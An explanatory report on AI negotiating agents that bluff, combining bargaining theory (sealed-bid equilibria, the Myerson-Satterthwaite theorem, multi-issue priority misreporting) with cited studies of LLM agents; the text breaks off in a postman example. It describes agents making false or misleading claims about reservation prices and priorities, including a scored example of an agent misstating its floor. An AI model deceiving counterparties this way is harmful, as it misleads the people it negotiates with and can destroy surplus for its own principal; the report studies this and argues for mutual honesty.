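# When both negotiating AI agents bluff: lost surplus, failed deals and the case for mutual honesty

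## Bluffing, surplus and the three ways a negotiation loses value

Negotiation is communication between parties who could gain from an agreement but disagree about its terms. People have long had lawyers, brokers and buying departments negotiate for them. Some now use AI agents, programs in which a large language model (software that produces text in answer to text) reads the other side's messages, writes replies, and makes or accepts offers. Walmart already uses such agents to settle small contracts with thousands of suppliers (Liang and Xu, 2026, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*). An agent's principal is the person or organisation it negotiates for.

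Human negotiators often bluff by claiming to have reached their limit when they have not, or by pretending to want things they plan to give away. AI agents can do the same, and when both principals use agents, both agents may bluff at once. The bluffs may cancel out and leave roughly the deal that honest agents would have struck, or they may lead to failed deals, wasted time and worse terms for the principals. If they do cause such losses, both principals might prefer a rule that requires both agents to be truthful.

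### One sale between two agents

Suppose a used printer is for sale. The buyer's principal would pay up to 100 for it, and the seller's principal would sell for 80 or more. These are their reservation prices, the worst prices they would accept. A reservation price usually reflects the deal a side could get elsewhere. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), for instance, each agent is told in its prompt that it can always trade on the open market at its reservation price if bargaining fails. If a dealer offers the seller 88 for the printer, the seller's reservation price rises from 80 to 88.

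Any price between 80 and 100 leaves both principals better off than no sale. Textbooks call this range the zone of possible agreement. At a price *p*, the buyer gains 100 − *p* and the seller gains *p* − 80. These gains add up to a surplus of 20, which is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost. The price divides the surplus without changing its size. If the buyer valued the printer at only 75, there would be no surplus and no zone of possible agreement, and walking away would be the right result.

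Each agent knows only its own principal's reservation price. Economists call a side's private information about itself its type, which can include more than a price. Cramton and Dees (1993), in *Promoting Honesty in Negotiation*, use the term "settlement preferences" for the reservation price, the pressure of time, and how much a side cares about each term of the agreement. In their account, negotiators misstate these preferences because a bargainer keeps bargaining as long as the concessions still to come seem worth the wait and the risk. The seller therefore benefits if the buyer thinks few concessions are left, and the natural way to create that belief is to seem stronger than one is.

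Our seller's agent therefore writes that it cannot go below 95. If the buyer's agent believes this and pays 95, the seller gets 15 of the 20 in surplus. But the buyer's agent has written, for the same reason, that it cannot go above 85. If both claims were true, no price would be acceptable to both sides, even though the principals actually have 20 to share. The sale will fail unless at least one agent backs down from its claim.

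### Four acts, three of them bluffs

In this report, a bluff is a claim or offer that an agent makes to mislead the other side about its own principal's reservation price or priorities. Four other negotiating practices are similar, and it helps to distinguish them from bluffing.

A seller's agent that opens at 120 has said nothing about its limit, but the offer is still a bluff if it is meant to make the limit look higher than it is. A series of offers can do this better than a single one. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) describes a prompt that includes advice to taper concessions to signal a limit. A seller's agent that moves from 110 to 102, then 98, then 96, suggests a floor of about 95 without saying anything false. An observer who knows the true limit can measure how far an offer is from it, but cannot tell from that distance whether the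 agent meant to mislead or was just asking for a lot.

Silence does not count as bluffing here, because an agent that declines to name its limit makes no claim and no offer. Cramton and Dees use a broader definition, under which concealment is deception if its aim is to create or support a false belief. The narrower definition has a practical advantage, because asking a principal to accept a rule against misstatement is very different from asking it to accept forced disclosure. An agent bound only by a rule against misstatement could still keep its limit private.

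A misleading true statement does count. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2016) calls this paltering and imagines a recruiter who has found only one suitable candidate, Claire. The recruiter truthfully tells her that more than 100 people applied and that the ten strongest got interviews, so Claire wrongly concludes that others are ready to take the job. Similarly, the printer's seller could say that four people asked about it this week but omit that none of them offered more than 70.

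The last kind of bluff is the outright false statement. In *Second Thoughts About Bluffing*, Carson (1993) considers a house seller who says $90,000 is the lowest acceptable price but would accept $80,000. Carson argues that, despite appearances, such a claim is typically not a lie. Whether it is a lie matters for the ethics of bargaining, but its effect on the surplus depends on what the buyer comes to believe, so the claim is a bluff either way.

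Miceli-Barone and colleagues score agents on a scale that makes nearly the same distinctions. A second language model, with access to both true reservation prices, reads the conversation and gives 0 for outright lies, 1 for claims that mislead but are technically true, and 2 for withholding information without misleading. Agents that are open about their limits score 3 or 4. One negotiation can contain several of these acts. In one example, an agent selling a loaf of bread with a true limit of $1.32 opened at $3.20 and later wrote that it could not go below $2.30.

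A negotiator can also bluff about its priorities. A buyer who needs the printer by Friday may pretend to care mostly about the warranty, then give it up in return for quick delivery. Cramton and Dees explain that the negotiator wants to appear to be making a concession while getting what it wanted anyway.

### Three losses, and a shift that is not a loss

If the seller's bluff works and the price is 97 instead of 90, the buyer gains 3 instead of 10 and the seller gains 17 instead of 10. The buyer's principal has reason to object, but the total surplus is still 20. Miceli-Barone and colleagues measure the split separately from the surplus by computing a "seller's advantage", the seller's gain minus the buyer's, which is 14 at a price of 97 and zero at 90. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes value discovery, finding trades that create gains,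 from value capture, securing a larger part of those gains for oneself.

Some scores fall when surplus is divided unevenly, even if none is lost. For single-price bargaining, Erdogan and colleagues use a normalised Nash product, 4(*v* − *p*)(*p* − *c*)/(*v* − *c*)², where *v* is the buyer's value, *c* the seller's cost and *p* the price. The printer scores 1 at a price of 90 and 0.51 at 97. The total surplus is the same at both prices, but the score falls by nearly half because it depends on how evenly the surplus is split as well as on whether there is a deal. Measuring how much surplus bluffing destroys therefore requires looking at total gains separately.

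**No deal.** If the two agents stick to 95 and 85, both principals get nothing and the whole surplus of 20 is lost. This is an impasse, a negotiation that ends without a deal although some deal would have benefited both sides. The usual measure is the agreement rate, the share of negotiations that end in a deal. It should cover only cases in which a worthwhile deal existed, since an agent that agrees to everything would otherwise look perfect. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) includes a check for such agents in its test of negotiating agents. In a tenth of the scenarios, no acceptable agreement exists and the correct result is to walk away. The agreement rate also gives a missed surplus of 2 the same weight as a missed surplus of 200. Measuring the share of available surplus that the agents realise avoids this problem.

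In a **late deal**, the agents settle only after several rounds of posturing. Liang and Xu model the delay with a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. A gain secured in round τ is worth δ^(τ−1) times its face value. With δ = 0.9 for both sides, a price of 90 in the first round is worth 10 to each. The same price in the fourth round is worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 to each, so together they lose 5.42 of the original surplus of 20. This discount can represent impatience or a one-in-ten chance each round that something outside the negotiation ends it.

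If one side is more patient than the other, the price affects how much value is lost to delay as well as how the gain is divided. If the buyer's discount factor is 0.7 and the seller's is still 0.9, a fourth-round deal is worth 10.72 in total at a price of 90 but 13.42 at 97, because more of the gain goes to the seller, who loses less by waiting.

In practice, an extra round may lose little value, since two programs can exchange offers in seconds. Liang and Xu present their discounted figures as a stress test for cases where delay does reduce a deal's value, and they report undiscounted figures as well. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes two simpler measures, the number of turns before agreement and the share of negotiations that succeed before a deadline, after which no deal is possible.

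The agents may also agree promptly but on **poor terms**. For example, the sale might also cover delivery time and a warranty. Delivery this week instead of next month is worth 12 to the buyer and costs the seller 4, while a warranty is worth 3 to the buyer and costs the seller 9. The buyer wants both and the seller would rather give neither, but their priorities differ, so an integrative trade is possible. If the seller concedes on delivery and the buyer concedes on the warranty, the surplus rises from 20 to 28.

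Now suppose each agent insists that both issues matter greatly to its side, and they meet halfway on each, with delivery in about two weeks and half the warranty. If halfway terms carry half the values and costs, the surplus is 21, and at a price of 97 each principal gains 10.5. With fast delivery, no warranty and a price of 98, each would have gained 14. This loss is easy to overlook because there is a signed agreement and both principals may think they did well.

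To measure the value a deal leaves unclaimed, a researcher needs to know both sides' true priorities. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) give each agent a private table of points for five issues, each with five possible settlements. Two issues allow an integrative trade. On a third, the two sides' interests directly conflict, and a fourth matters little to either side. On the fifth, which they call compatible, both sides want the same settlement and only have to realize it. This makes 3,125 possible packages, few enough for a computer to score them all. The researchers can then check whether a deal lies on the Pareto frontier, the set of packages that cannot be improved for one side without hurting the other, and how much of the highest possible joint score it leaves unclaimed.

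A package can be on the frontier and still have a low joint score. For example, if a package gives one side its favourite settlement on every issue, it is on the frontier because any change would hurt that side, even if the joint score is low. The joint score also counts a point for one side as equal to a point for the other, an assumption that matters only when the sides can't use a price to move gains between them.

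Agents can lose value in all three ways without bluffing, for example through incompetence, so attributing a loss to bluffing requires a comparison. Li and colleagues make one possible by instructing some pairs of agents to describe their priorities truthfully and explicitly permitting other pairs to misrepresent theirs.

### How an agent gets its mandate

The agent has no use for a printer, so its goal depends largely on its system prompt, a standing text that the model receives before the first message and that the other side does not see. Liang and Xu write that "the prompt serves as the agent's mandate".

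Such a prompt states an objective, sometimes as a formula. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), the buyer's agent has to maximise its reservation price minus the price it pays, and it scores zero if there is no agreement. The prompt forbids it to pay more than its reservation price or to reveal its reservation price in a message. When a negotiation covers several issues, the prompt also has to state the agent's priorities. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) uses a prompt that marks each term of a car sale as critical, important or flexible, and the agent is meant to use the flexible terms as bargaining chips.

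Prompts also contain private facts. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes a car owner who asks $15,000, gives $12,000 as the minimum, and tells the agent not to reveal that minimum or the owner's eagerness to sell. The owner also tells the agent to walk away below $11,500, so the briefing contains two floors, which is probably how people talk about their limits. Liu's mandates are more exact. The agent may accept anything above one threshold without asking, must never go below the reservation price, and must consult its principal about offers in between. Prompts can also come from a conversation. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), short interviews supplied the prices and bargaining style for agents that traded employees' real belongings.

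A principal might want such an agent to bluff because being honest about one's limit can cost money. Erdogan and colleagues describe a buyer who hopes to pay $500 but would go to $1,000. The agent needs the higher figure to know when to walk away, but a seller who learns that figure knows how much more to ask for. In Liu's test, once an agent discloses its limit, the scripted counterparty offers exactly that amount and does not move. Liu describes this opponent as deliberately harsh, but a principal can't rule out meeting one like it.

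That argument supports only silence, not bluffing. Liu derives the agent's duties from the law of agency and includes both confidentiality, which covers the principal's limit, and candour, which rules out false claims on the principal's behalf. An agent that keeps quiet satisfies both, while one that gives 95 as its floor when the floor is 80 keeps the secret but breaches candour. Cramton and Dees make the case for going further than silence, which is that a believed bluff creates the appearance of strength and moves the price, whereas silence only hides weakness. A principal may also bluff defensively, because it expects the other agent to bluff and may not want to be the only honest party. Both motives apply equally to the other principal, and principals who act on them leave out of account the surplus they may lose together.

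### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal theory derives what each side would do given its information and aims. It can show that some loss is unavoidable, as an impossibility theorem does for sales in which each side's limit is private. It assumes people like the inhabitants of Metopia, Cramton and Dees's imaginary country, who are perfectly rational, care only for themselves and feel no guilt about deceiving. Laboratory experiments use real people. Experimenters assign the reservation prices, so they know the surplus exactly, and they can vary one condition at a time, though the stakes are usually modest.

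Market records come from negotiations with real stakes, but they don't contain reservation prices. When a sale fails, it's therefore impossible to know from the record alone whether the two sides missed a worthwhile deal or were right to walk away. *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, which uses about 265,000 bargaining sequences from the wholesale used-car trade, has to estimate or bound what buyers and sellers thought the cars were worth.

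In experiments with AI agents, researchers know each side's limits, can run very large numbers of negotiations, and can change a single sentence of a prompt and run everything again. But these experiments are less realistic than commercial negotiations. Liang and Xu deliberately left out the approval rules, cost databases and human sign-off that surround commercial purchasing systems, because they wanted to compare the models' own bargaining with a theoretical benchmark. The findings of such a study apply primarily to the models and prompts it tested, and a company that deploys an agent will usually use different ones.

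## Theory of price bargaining: whether two bluffs cancel out

An experienced negotiator will not believe the printer's seller who claims to be unable to go below 95. Experienced negotiators expect the other side to exaggerate, so they discount what they hear. If each side discounts the other's claims by about as much as they were exaggerated, nobody is misled, and the price should be roughly what two honest agents would have agreed on. Mutual bluffing would then be a harmless custom.

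### The argument that bluffing is harmless

Albert Carr's 1968 essay comparing business to poker is the best-known defence of bluffing. Sherwood's *A Lie Is a Lie* (2021) rejects that defence, describing Carr's position as the claim that business has its own rules, under which nobody owes anybody the truth and managers need only obey the law. The comparison with poker is limited because the pot is the same size whoever wins it, whereas the surplus from a sale disappears if the buyer and seller fail to agree.

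Strudler (1995), in *On the Ethics of Deception in Negotiation*, made the stronger claim that lies about reservation prices help both sides. Neither side dares to tell a stranger its limit, but each can exaggerate in a way that the other knows how to decode, so some information gets across safely. The two sides don't have to agree to this, as long as both know what to expect. Strudler (2023), in *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation*, rejects consent as a justification and argues instead that negotiators assume the risk of hearing such lies, provided the setting is fair.

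Sherwood, although an opponent, supplies a useful premise for this argument: a lie can hardly harm someone who does not believe it. Dees and Cramton (1995), in *Deception and Mutual Trust*, also grant that skilled negotiators may decode one another's false statements with little harm. They doubt that negotiators often decode so well, and offer inflated letters of recommendation as a comparison. They add that bluffs can do harm even when they fool no one, because people walk away in frustration.

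Strudler's example shows how the decoding can fail. A taxi driver in Madrid feigned shock at Strudler's luggage and said it would not fit in the taxi. Strudler believed this and rented a car instead, and the driver was outraged that Strudler had not haggled. Sherwood adds an invented example in which two believed bluffs put the sale of a machine at risk, as the claims of 95 and 85 did with the printer.

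In both stories the deal is at risk because someone believes a bluff. A defender of bluffing can reply that this is a beginner's mistake, and that two agents who properly discounted each other's claims would have closed both deals. Testing this reply requires a model in which nobody makes that mistake.

### A game in which nobody is fooled

*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) models a sale in which the buyer and the seller each submit one sealed offer. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the price midway between the two. Otherwise there is no sale and no second attempt. In the standard example, the buyer's value *v* and the seller's cost *c* are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each side knows its own figure and these odds, and cares only about its average gain.

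An honest buyer bids *v* and an honest seller asks *c*. The rules treat the two offers as limits and split the difference, so a bid below *v* or an ask above *c* is a bluff about the reservation price. Honesty does not last because a small bluff gains the bluffer more than it loses. If an honest seller raises its ask by a tiny amount, the price rises by half that amount on every sale that still happens. The only sales lost are those to buyers who bid almost exactly the seller's cost, and these were worth almost nothing to the seller.

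The more the seller exaggerates, the more valuable the additional sales it loses, so at some point it should stop exaggerating further. An equilibrium is a pair of bidding rules where neither side can gain by changing its rule while the other side keeps its own. In the best-known equilibrium of this game, the buyer bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and the seller asks 2*c*/3 + 1/4.

If buyers follow their rule, their bids are spread evenly between 1/12 and 3/4. A seller who slightly raises an ask of *a* gains half the increase on every bid between the new ask and 3/4, but loses sales worth *a* − *c* each on bids just above *a*. The best ask balances these effects, so (3/4 − *a*)/2 = *a* − *c*, which gives the seller's rule, *a* = 2*c*/3 + 1/4. The buyer's rule follows in the same way. A sale requires the bid to be at least the ask, which under these rules means that *v* must exceed *c* by at least 1/4.

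For the printer, suppose both agents know that any buyer's value and any seller's cost lie between 60 and 120. The buyer's agent then bids two thirds of its principal's value plus 25, and the seller's agent asks two thirds of its principal's cost plus 35. With a value of 100 and a cost of 80, the bid is 91.67 and the ask is 88.33, so the printer sells for 90. Honest agents would have settled on the same price, so the two bluffs cancel exactly here, as the defenders of bluffing would expect.

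Now suppose the seller's cost is 90. The ask rises to 95 while the bid stays at 91.67, so the sale fails. Honest agents would have traded at 95, and each principal would have gained 5. In this market, any sale with a surplus below 15 fails in the same way.

Nobody in this game is deceived, because the bidding rules make it possible to calculate an agent's true value from its offer. A seller who saw a bid of 91.67, for example, could work out that the printer was worth exactly 100 to the buyer. But even if the agents discount each other's offers perfectly, the deal still fails when the seller asks for more than the buyer bids. Letting them reopen the talks after a failure would not help much, because agents who expected a second chance would bluff harder the first time.

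The bids in this game are binding. Non-binding messages exchanged before the bidding raise separate questions, which belong to the theory of cheap talk.

### No bluff, one bluff and two

The size of the loss from failed sales depends on the outcome used for comparison. If both sides are honest, every worthwhile deal closes, and the average surplus is 1/6, or 1/12 for each side. If both bluff as in the equilibrium above, some of those deals fail, and the average falls to 9/64, or 9/128 for each side. Both averages are over all possible pairs, including the half in which the seller values the printer more and no sale should happen.

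The figures for the case in between, with one honest agent and one bluffer, are this report's own calculation. Suppose the buyer's agent always bids its true value and the seller's agent knows this. The bids are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the seller's balance becomes (1 − *a*)/2 = *a* − *c*, and the best ask is (1 + 2*c*)/3. A seller with cost *c* then expects to gain (1 − *c*)²/3, which averages 1/9 over all sellers. The honest buyer gains 1/27 on average.

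| | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total | Worthwhile deals closed | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 1/12 (0.083) | 1/12 (0.083) | 1/6 (0.167) | 100% | 0% |
| Only the seller bluffs | 1/9 (0.111) | 1/27 (0.037) | 4/27 (0.148) | 67% | 11.1% |
| Both bluff | 9/128 (0.070) | 9/128 (0.070) | 9/64 (0.141) | 56% | 15.6% |

A lone bluffer gains a third more than it would under mutual honesty, while the honest side loses more than half of what it would have gained. If the second side also bluffs, the split becomes even again but the total surplus falls further, so the two bluffs cancel out only in their effect on how the surplus is divided.

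The victim of a one-sided bluff still has good reason to bluff back, since doing so nearly doubles its gain, from 0.037 to 0.070. All these figures are averages taken before either side learns its own value or cost, so they don't show whether buyers with certain values or sellers with certain costs do better when everyone bluffs, which matters for the choice of rules.

When both sides bluff, about 44 per cent of worthwhile deals fail, but those deals account for only 15.6 per cent of the possible surplus because they are the small ones. Judging the damage by the agreement rate alone would therefore overstate it almost threefold. The average missed deal is worth about 0.12 and the average completed deal 0.5. In the printer market, those values are about 7 and 30, and the average surplus per meeting of a buyer and a seller falls from 10 to 8.44.

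### Why other bargaining rules don't recover the loss

Several rounds of offers or a mediator might do better than a single round of sealed bids, but no procedure can close every worthwhile deal under the conditions set out in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved this for cases where four conditions hold: each side acts in its own interest; each is free to stay out if, knowing its own figure, it expects to lose by taking part; no outsider contributes money; and the two sides' figures are independent and can fall anywhere within overlapping ranges, so neither side can be sure beforehand that a worthwhile deal exists.

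The proof begins with a simplification called the revelation principle, which applies to any equilibrium of any bargaining procedure, however many rounds, threats and messages the procedure allows. We can imagine a mediator who asks each side in confidence for its true figure, works out what a side with that figure would have done in the original procedure, and does it for them. Neither side can gain by lying to this mediator. If one could, it could also have gained in the original procedure by acting as though its figure were different, so the original behaviour would not have been an equilibrium.

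Every procedure, however much bluffing it involves, therefore has the same outcomes as some incentive-compatible procedure, in which honest reporting is each side's best choice if the other side is honest. Searching only the incentive-compatible procedures is enough to find out what bargaining can achieve.

For the sealed-bid game, the equivalent mediator allows a sale only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4, and sets the price at (*v* + *c* + 1/2)/3. Both agents report truthfully to this mediator, but only because its rules already include the bluffs they would have made, so the same deals fail as before. Incentive-compatible rules therefore don't prevent failed deals by themselves.

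A seller will report its cost honestly only if it gains at least as much as it would by overstating it. A seller with a cost of 80 can always claim a cost of 81. It would then sell as often and on the same terms as a seller whose cost really is 81, and keep 1 more on each sale. To remove the temptation, the bargaining procedure must leave the seller with a cost of 80 better off than the one with a cost of 81 by at least that extra gain. The same holds for 81 against 82, and so on up to the highest cost in the range, and these gains add up. Economists call the total an information rent, the gain a side must receive because only it knows its own cost or value.

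Suppose costs and values lie on the scale from 0 to 1 and every worthwhile deal closes. A seller with cost *t* sells whenever the buyer's value is above *t*, which happens with probability 1 − *t*. Adding up these probabilities from *c* to 1 gives a rent of (1 − *c*)²/2 for a seller with cost *c*, and the average over all sellers is 1/6. By the same reasoning, a buyer with value *v* earns a rent of *v*²/2, which also averages 1/6.

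The two sides together must therefore receive 1/3 on average, but the deals produce only 1/6. An outsider has to supply the missing 1/6, a subsidy as large as the whole expected gain from trade. In the printer market, the two sides must receive an average of 20 per meeting, but the sales produce only 10.

A simple scheme shows how the subsidy would be spent. The buyer pays the cost that the seller reports, and the seller receives the value that the buyer reports. If the buyer reports a value of 100 and the seller reports a cost of 80, the buyer pays 80 and the seller receives 100. Neither agent's report affects the price its own side faces, so a false report can only lose a good sale or bring about a bad one. Both agents are therefore honest, and each principal gains 20, but a third party has to pay the 20 difference between the two prices. The theorem implies that any scheme closing every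 worthwhile deal in this market needs at least as large a subsidy on average.

Without a subsidy, some worthwhile deals must fail. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that, in the example with figures between 0 and 1, the deals closed under any procedure must have an average surplus of at least 1/2. If every worthwhile deal closed, the average would be only 1/3. Small deals are the problem because each adds little surplus, yet allowing it makes it more profitable for every seller with a lower cost and every buyer with a higher value to imitate the parties to that deal.

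The best procedure therefore keeps the largest deals and drops the smallest until the average surplus reaches 1/2. If it keeps all deals with a surplus of at least *g*, the average is (1 + 2*g*)/3, which equals 1/2 when *g* is 1/4. The two bluffers reach the same cut-off in the sealed-bid game, so their total of 9/64 is the most that any unsubsidised procedure can deliver in this example. More skilful agents would not raise it, since the bidders in the model already calculate perfectly.

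The theorem does not cover an enforced honesty rule, because it assumes that each side may report whatever suits it. If someone could check reports against the principals' actual limits and punish false ones, both agents would make true offers and the sealed-bid game would deliver the full expected surplus of 1/6. Enforcement is needed because an agent facing an honest opponent can raise its expected gain from 1/12 to 1/9 by bluffing.

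The surplus also depends on who sets the trading rules. Myerson and Satterthwaite considered a broker who handles all trade and sets the terms for profit. In the same example, this broker earns the most by allowing only deals with a surplus of at least 1/2, twice the cut-off that mutual bluffing produces. The total surplus falls to 1/12, half of what honest trade would create, and the broker keeps half of that 1/12.

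### Bluffing can cost more than this

The 9/64 is a maximum, and bargainers may well end up below it. Leininger, Linhart and Radner's *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes two infinite families of equilibria for the same game with the same even odds. In one family the offers change smoothly with the bidder's figure, and in the other they move in steps. The best of these equilibria reach 9/64, and others are less efficient.

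An equilibrium with steps shows how this happens. Suppose everyone in the printer market expects a price of 90. Buyers who value the printer at 90 or more bid 90, and the rest bid 60. Sellers with a cost of 90 or less ask 90, and the rest ask 120. No agent can gain by naming another figure. But a buyer with a value of 88 bids 60 and a seller with a cost of 62 asks 90, so they fail to trade and lose a surplus of 26 that they would have realised under the smoother bidding rules.

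The average surplus per meeting is 7.5, compared with 8.44 before. If the expected price is 110, the average falls to about 4.2, because few buyers value the printer that highly. There is also an equilibrium in which all buyers bid 60, all sellers ask 120 and nobody trades. Neither side can gain by changing only its own offer, because no change would bring it a profitable sale.

The equilibrium two agents reach depends on what each expects of the other, which the theory does not determine. The smooth equilibrium has some experimental support. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* found in eight laboratory experiments that people's behaviour broadly resembled it and that they captured a large part of the available gains.

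Even the best equilibrium reaches the ceiling only because the example's assumptions are so simple. Satterthwaite and Williams (1989), in *Bilateral trade with the sealed bid k-double auction*, studied a wider class of games, in which the price may lie at any fixed point between the bid and the ask and the two sides may hold other beliefs about each other. They again found many equilibria, and for almost all beliefs these were inefficient even after allowing for each side's ability to misreport, so some other procedure could have done better.

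### When the theorem does not apply

The clearest exception is a sale in which both sides know from the start that there is something to gain. If everybody knows that buyers value the printer at 90 or more and that sellers would accept 90 or less, a fixed price of 90 closes every deal, and nobody has a reason to bluff because no report changes the price. This requires shared knowledge, which the original printer example lacks. The surplus there is 20, but neither agent can tell from its own principal's figure whether any surplus exists. The exception also shows only that a suitable rule exists. Agents who are free to haggle may prefer to try for a better price.

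Some distributions with gaps are also exceptions. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, with equal odds. The only pair that should trade is a cost of 1 with a value of 3, and a fixed price of 2 lets exactly that pair trade. If every figure in between has even a small chance of occurring, no procedure is perfect. But when those figures are rare, a price of 2 still closes nearly every worthwhile deal, so the exception is useful in practice even where it doesn't strictly hold.

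The theorem also assumes that both sides are neutral about risk. A risk-averse principal wants less bluffing, because a bluff risks a modest gain for the chance of a larger one. At the extreme, if a principal cares only about getting some gain, however small, the best offer in the sealed-bid game is almost honest. If both principals were like that, almost no surplus would be lost.

The standard model assumes that what someone will pay for the printer does not depend on how much money they have. Garratt and Pycia (2014) drop that assumption in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* and let willingness to pay rise with wealth. In their main example, having the good makes each unit of money more useful, and a lottery solves the problem. The winner takes the good and all the money the two sides hold, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of that money.

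If the seller has 100 and the buyer has 300, the buyer wins three times in four. The lottery leaves the seller's expected benefit unchanged and raises the buyer's, and no alternative would be better for both. Neither can gain by lying, because the lottery does not use their reports.

Few people would stake all their money on a printer, so the example is mainly of theoretical interest. Garratt and Pycia's general result covers more ordinary preferences, if private information has little effect on what each side wants or the range of possible types is narrow enough. Their solutions may still use lotteries, which aren't part of ordinary price bargaining. Wealth effects are also probably slight in a small purchase.

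Garratt and Pycia also list several exceptions that others had found. If the two sides' figures are correlated, each side can infer something about the other's figure from its own, and a procedure can discourage false reports by using bets on that connection. Efficient trade may also be possible if both sides already own part of a divisible good, because neither knows in advance whether it will buy or sell, so it is less clear in which direction to lie.

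With many buyers and many sellers, trade can come close to full efficiency, because an agent that bluffs about its limit tends to lose the deal to a competitor. A seller of common office printers on a busy marketplace is close to that situation, while a supplier negotiating a custom part with its only customer is closer to the two-person game.

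## Theory of multi-issue bargaining: trades lost when priorities are misreported

When a deal covers more than price, two agents that misstate their priorities can agree quickly and still lose surplus, as the printer's buyer and seller did when they met halfway on delivery and the warranty. They can lose even more if each believes the other's stated priorities and concedes on the wrong issue.

Suppose a customer's agent and a supplier's agent have fixed the price of an order and still have to settle the delivery date and the payment date. The customer scores 70 points if delivery goes entirely its way and 30 if payment does. The supplier scores 30 for delivery and 70 for payment. The agents can also compromise on either date, in which case each side gets a proportional share of its points.

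If both agents describe their priorities honestly, the customer gets its delivery date and the supplier gets its payment date. Each scores 70, for a total of 140. If both claim that the two terms matter equally, they will probably meet halfway on each, for a total of 100. If each claims to care more about the term it cares less about, and each believes the other, the customer gets its way on payment and the supplier gets its way on delivery. Each then scores 30, for a total of 60, the lowest that any division of these two terms can produce.

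The two sides have equal scores in each of the three cases, so the bluffs' effects on the split cancel out, as they did in the printer sale. But the bluffs leave both principals worse off. This is true even if a customer's point is not worth the same as a supplier's, because each principal prefers 70 to 50 and 50 to 30.

### How a false concession buys a real one

An agent that knows what the other side wants most can pretend to want it too, then demand concessions in return for giving it up. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1992) describe this ploy in *Multidimensional Bargains and the Desirability of Ex Post Inefficiency* and warn that the agent may end up with most of the thing it only pretended to want.

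An example in which a neutral program divides the two terms shows both the gain and the danger. Suppose each agent splits 100 points between delivery and payment to report how much each term matters. The program then chooses the division that gives both sides the highest equal score, based on these reports. The table shows what the principals actually get.

| Customer reports (delivery/payment) | Supplier reports (delivery/payment) | Customer's true score | Supplier's true score | Total |
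|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 (honest) | 30/70 (honest) | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| 70/30 (honest) | 50/50 | 58.3 | 75 | 133.3 |
| 70/30 (honest) | 69/31 | 50.4 | 78.4 | 128.8 |
| 50/50 | 50/50 (halfway on each term) | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 31/69 | 69/31 | 30 | 30 | 60 |

In the third row, the supplier's agent claims almost the same priorities as the customer. The program gives the supplier its way on payment, but the supplier has reported this as worth only 31 points, so the program adds 28 per cent of the delivery term as compensation. The supplier gets everything it wanted and a share of what the customer wanted, while appearing to have given up most of what it valued.

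The supplier's false weights have to stay just short of the customer's weights. If the supplier's agent reported 71/29, the program would calculate that delivery matters more to the supplier than to the customer and would give the supplier most of it. The supplier's true score would then fall to 21.

The customer's agent has the same incentive to lie. If it tells the mirror image of the supplier's most profitable lie, the last row of the table shows the outcome. Each agent's report would have worked well against an honest opponent, but together the two reports give each side the term it values less.

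Lax and Sebenius, who wrote about negotiation for managers, call this the tension between creating and claiming value. The agents can find the trade worth 140 only if they reveal which issues matter most to them, but an agent that does so lets the other side demand more in return for conceding on those issues.

### Pretending to oppose what both sides want

Some terms involve no conflict. Suppose the customer and the supplier must also choose between one monthly invoice and a separate invoice for each delivery. Both prefer the monthly invoice, which is worth 20 points to each. Honest agents choose it, raising the combined total from 140 to 180.

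The customer's agent might pretend to want separate invoices so that it can concede them later. If the supplier's agent believes this, it might give up a quarter of the payment term in return. The customer then scores 97.5 and the supplier 72.5, for a total of 170. The trick works for the customer but lowers the total by 10 points, because the payment term is worth more to the supplier than to the customer. If the supplier had paid in cash instead, the trick would have changed only how the total was divided.

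The trick fails if the supplier's agent decides that invoices aren't worth arguing over and lets the customer have what it asked for. Each side then loses 20. They lose the same amount if both agents use the trick. Each says it wants separate invoices, they agree at once, and the total falls from 180 to 140. Nothing in the conversation would reveal the mistake, because both agents appear to have got what they wanted.

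### Postmen who hide letters or invent them

Computer scientists studied lies between negotiating programs long before language models could negotiate. *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, its application to task oriented domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) considers agents that each have a list of tasks and can save effort by redistributing them. In an earlier paper, *The case of the lying postman*, the agents are postmen who can exchange letters before they set out. A postman can lie by hiding a letter or inventing a decoy, a letter that nobody needs delivered.

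Whether such lies benefit the liar depends partly on which deals the rules allow. In an all-or-nothing deal, a lottery decides which postman delivers everything. Suppose the postmen set the odds so that both save the same distance on average. Both have letters for the same two houses, which lie 5 kilometres from the post office in opposite directions. Each would walk 20 kilometres alone but expects to walk 10 with an even lottery.

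If one postman hides a letter, he seems to need to walk only 10 kilometres, and the chance that he must deliver everything falls to one in four. But if the lottery picks his colleague, he still has to deliver the hidden letter himself. His expected walk is therefore 12.5 kilometres, 2.5 more than if he had been honest.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that under all-or-nothing deals, an agent cannot gain by lying in a concave domain. A domain is concave if an extra task never adds more work to a large set of tasks than to a smaller set within it. A road network with loops can break this condition, as another invented case shows.

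Three separate roads, each 10 kilometres long, run from the post office to a village. The village postman has one letter, for the village, and would walk 20 kilometres to deliver it alone. His colleague has letters for two houses, one 2.5 kilometres along the north road and the other 2.5 kilometres along the south road, and would walk 10 kilometres alone. A single trip out by the north road and back by the south road delivers everything in 20 kilometres. Under the equal-savings lottery, the village postman expects to walk 15 kilometres and his colleague 5.

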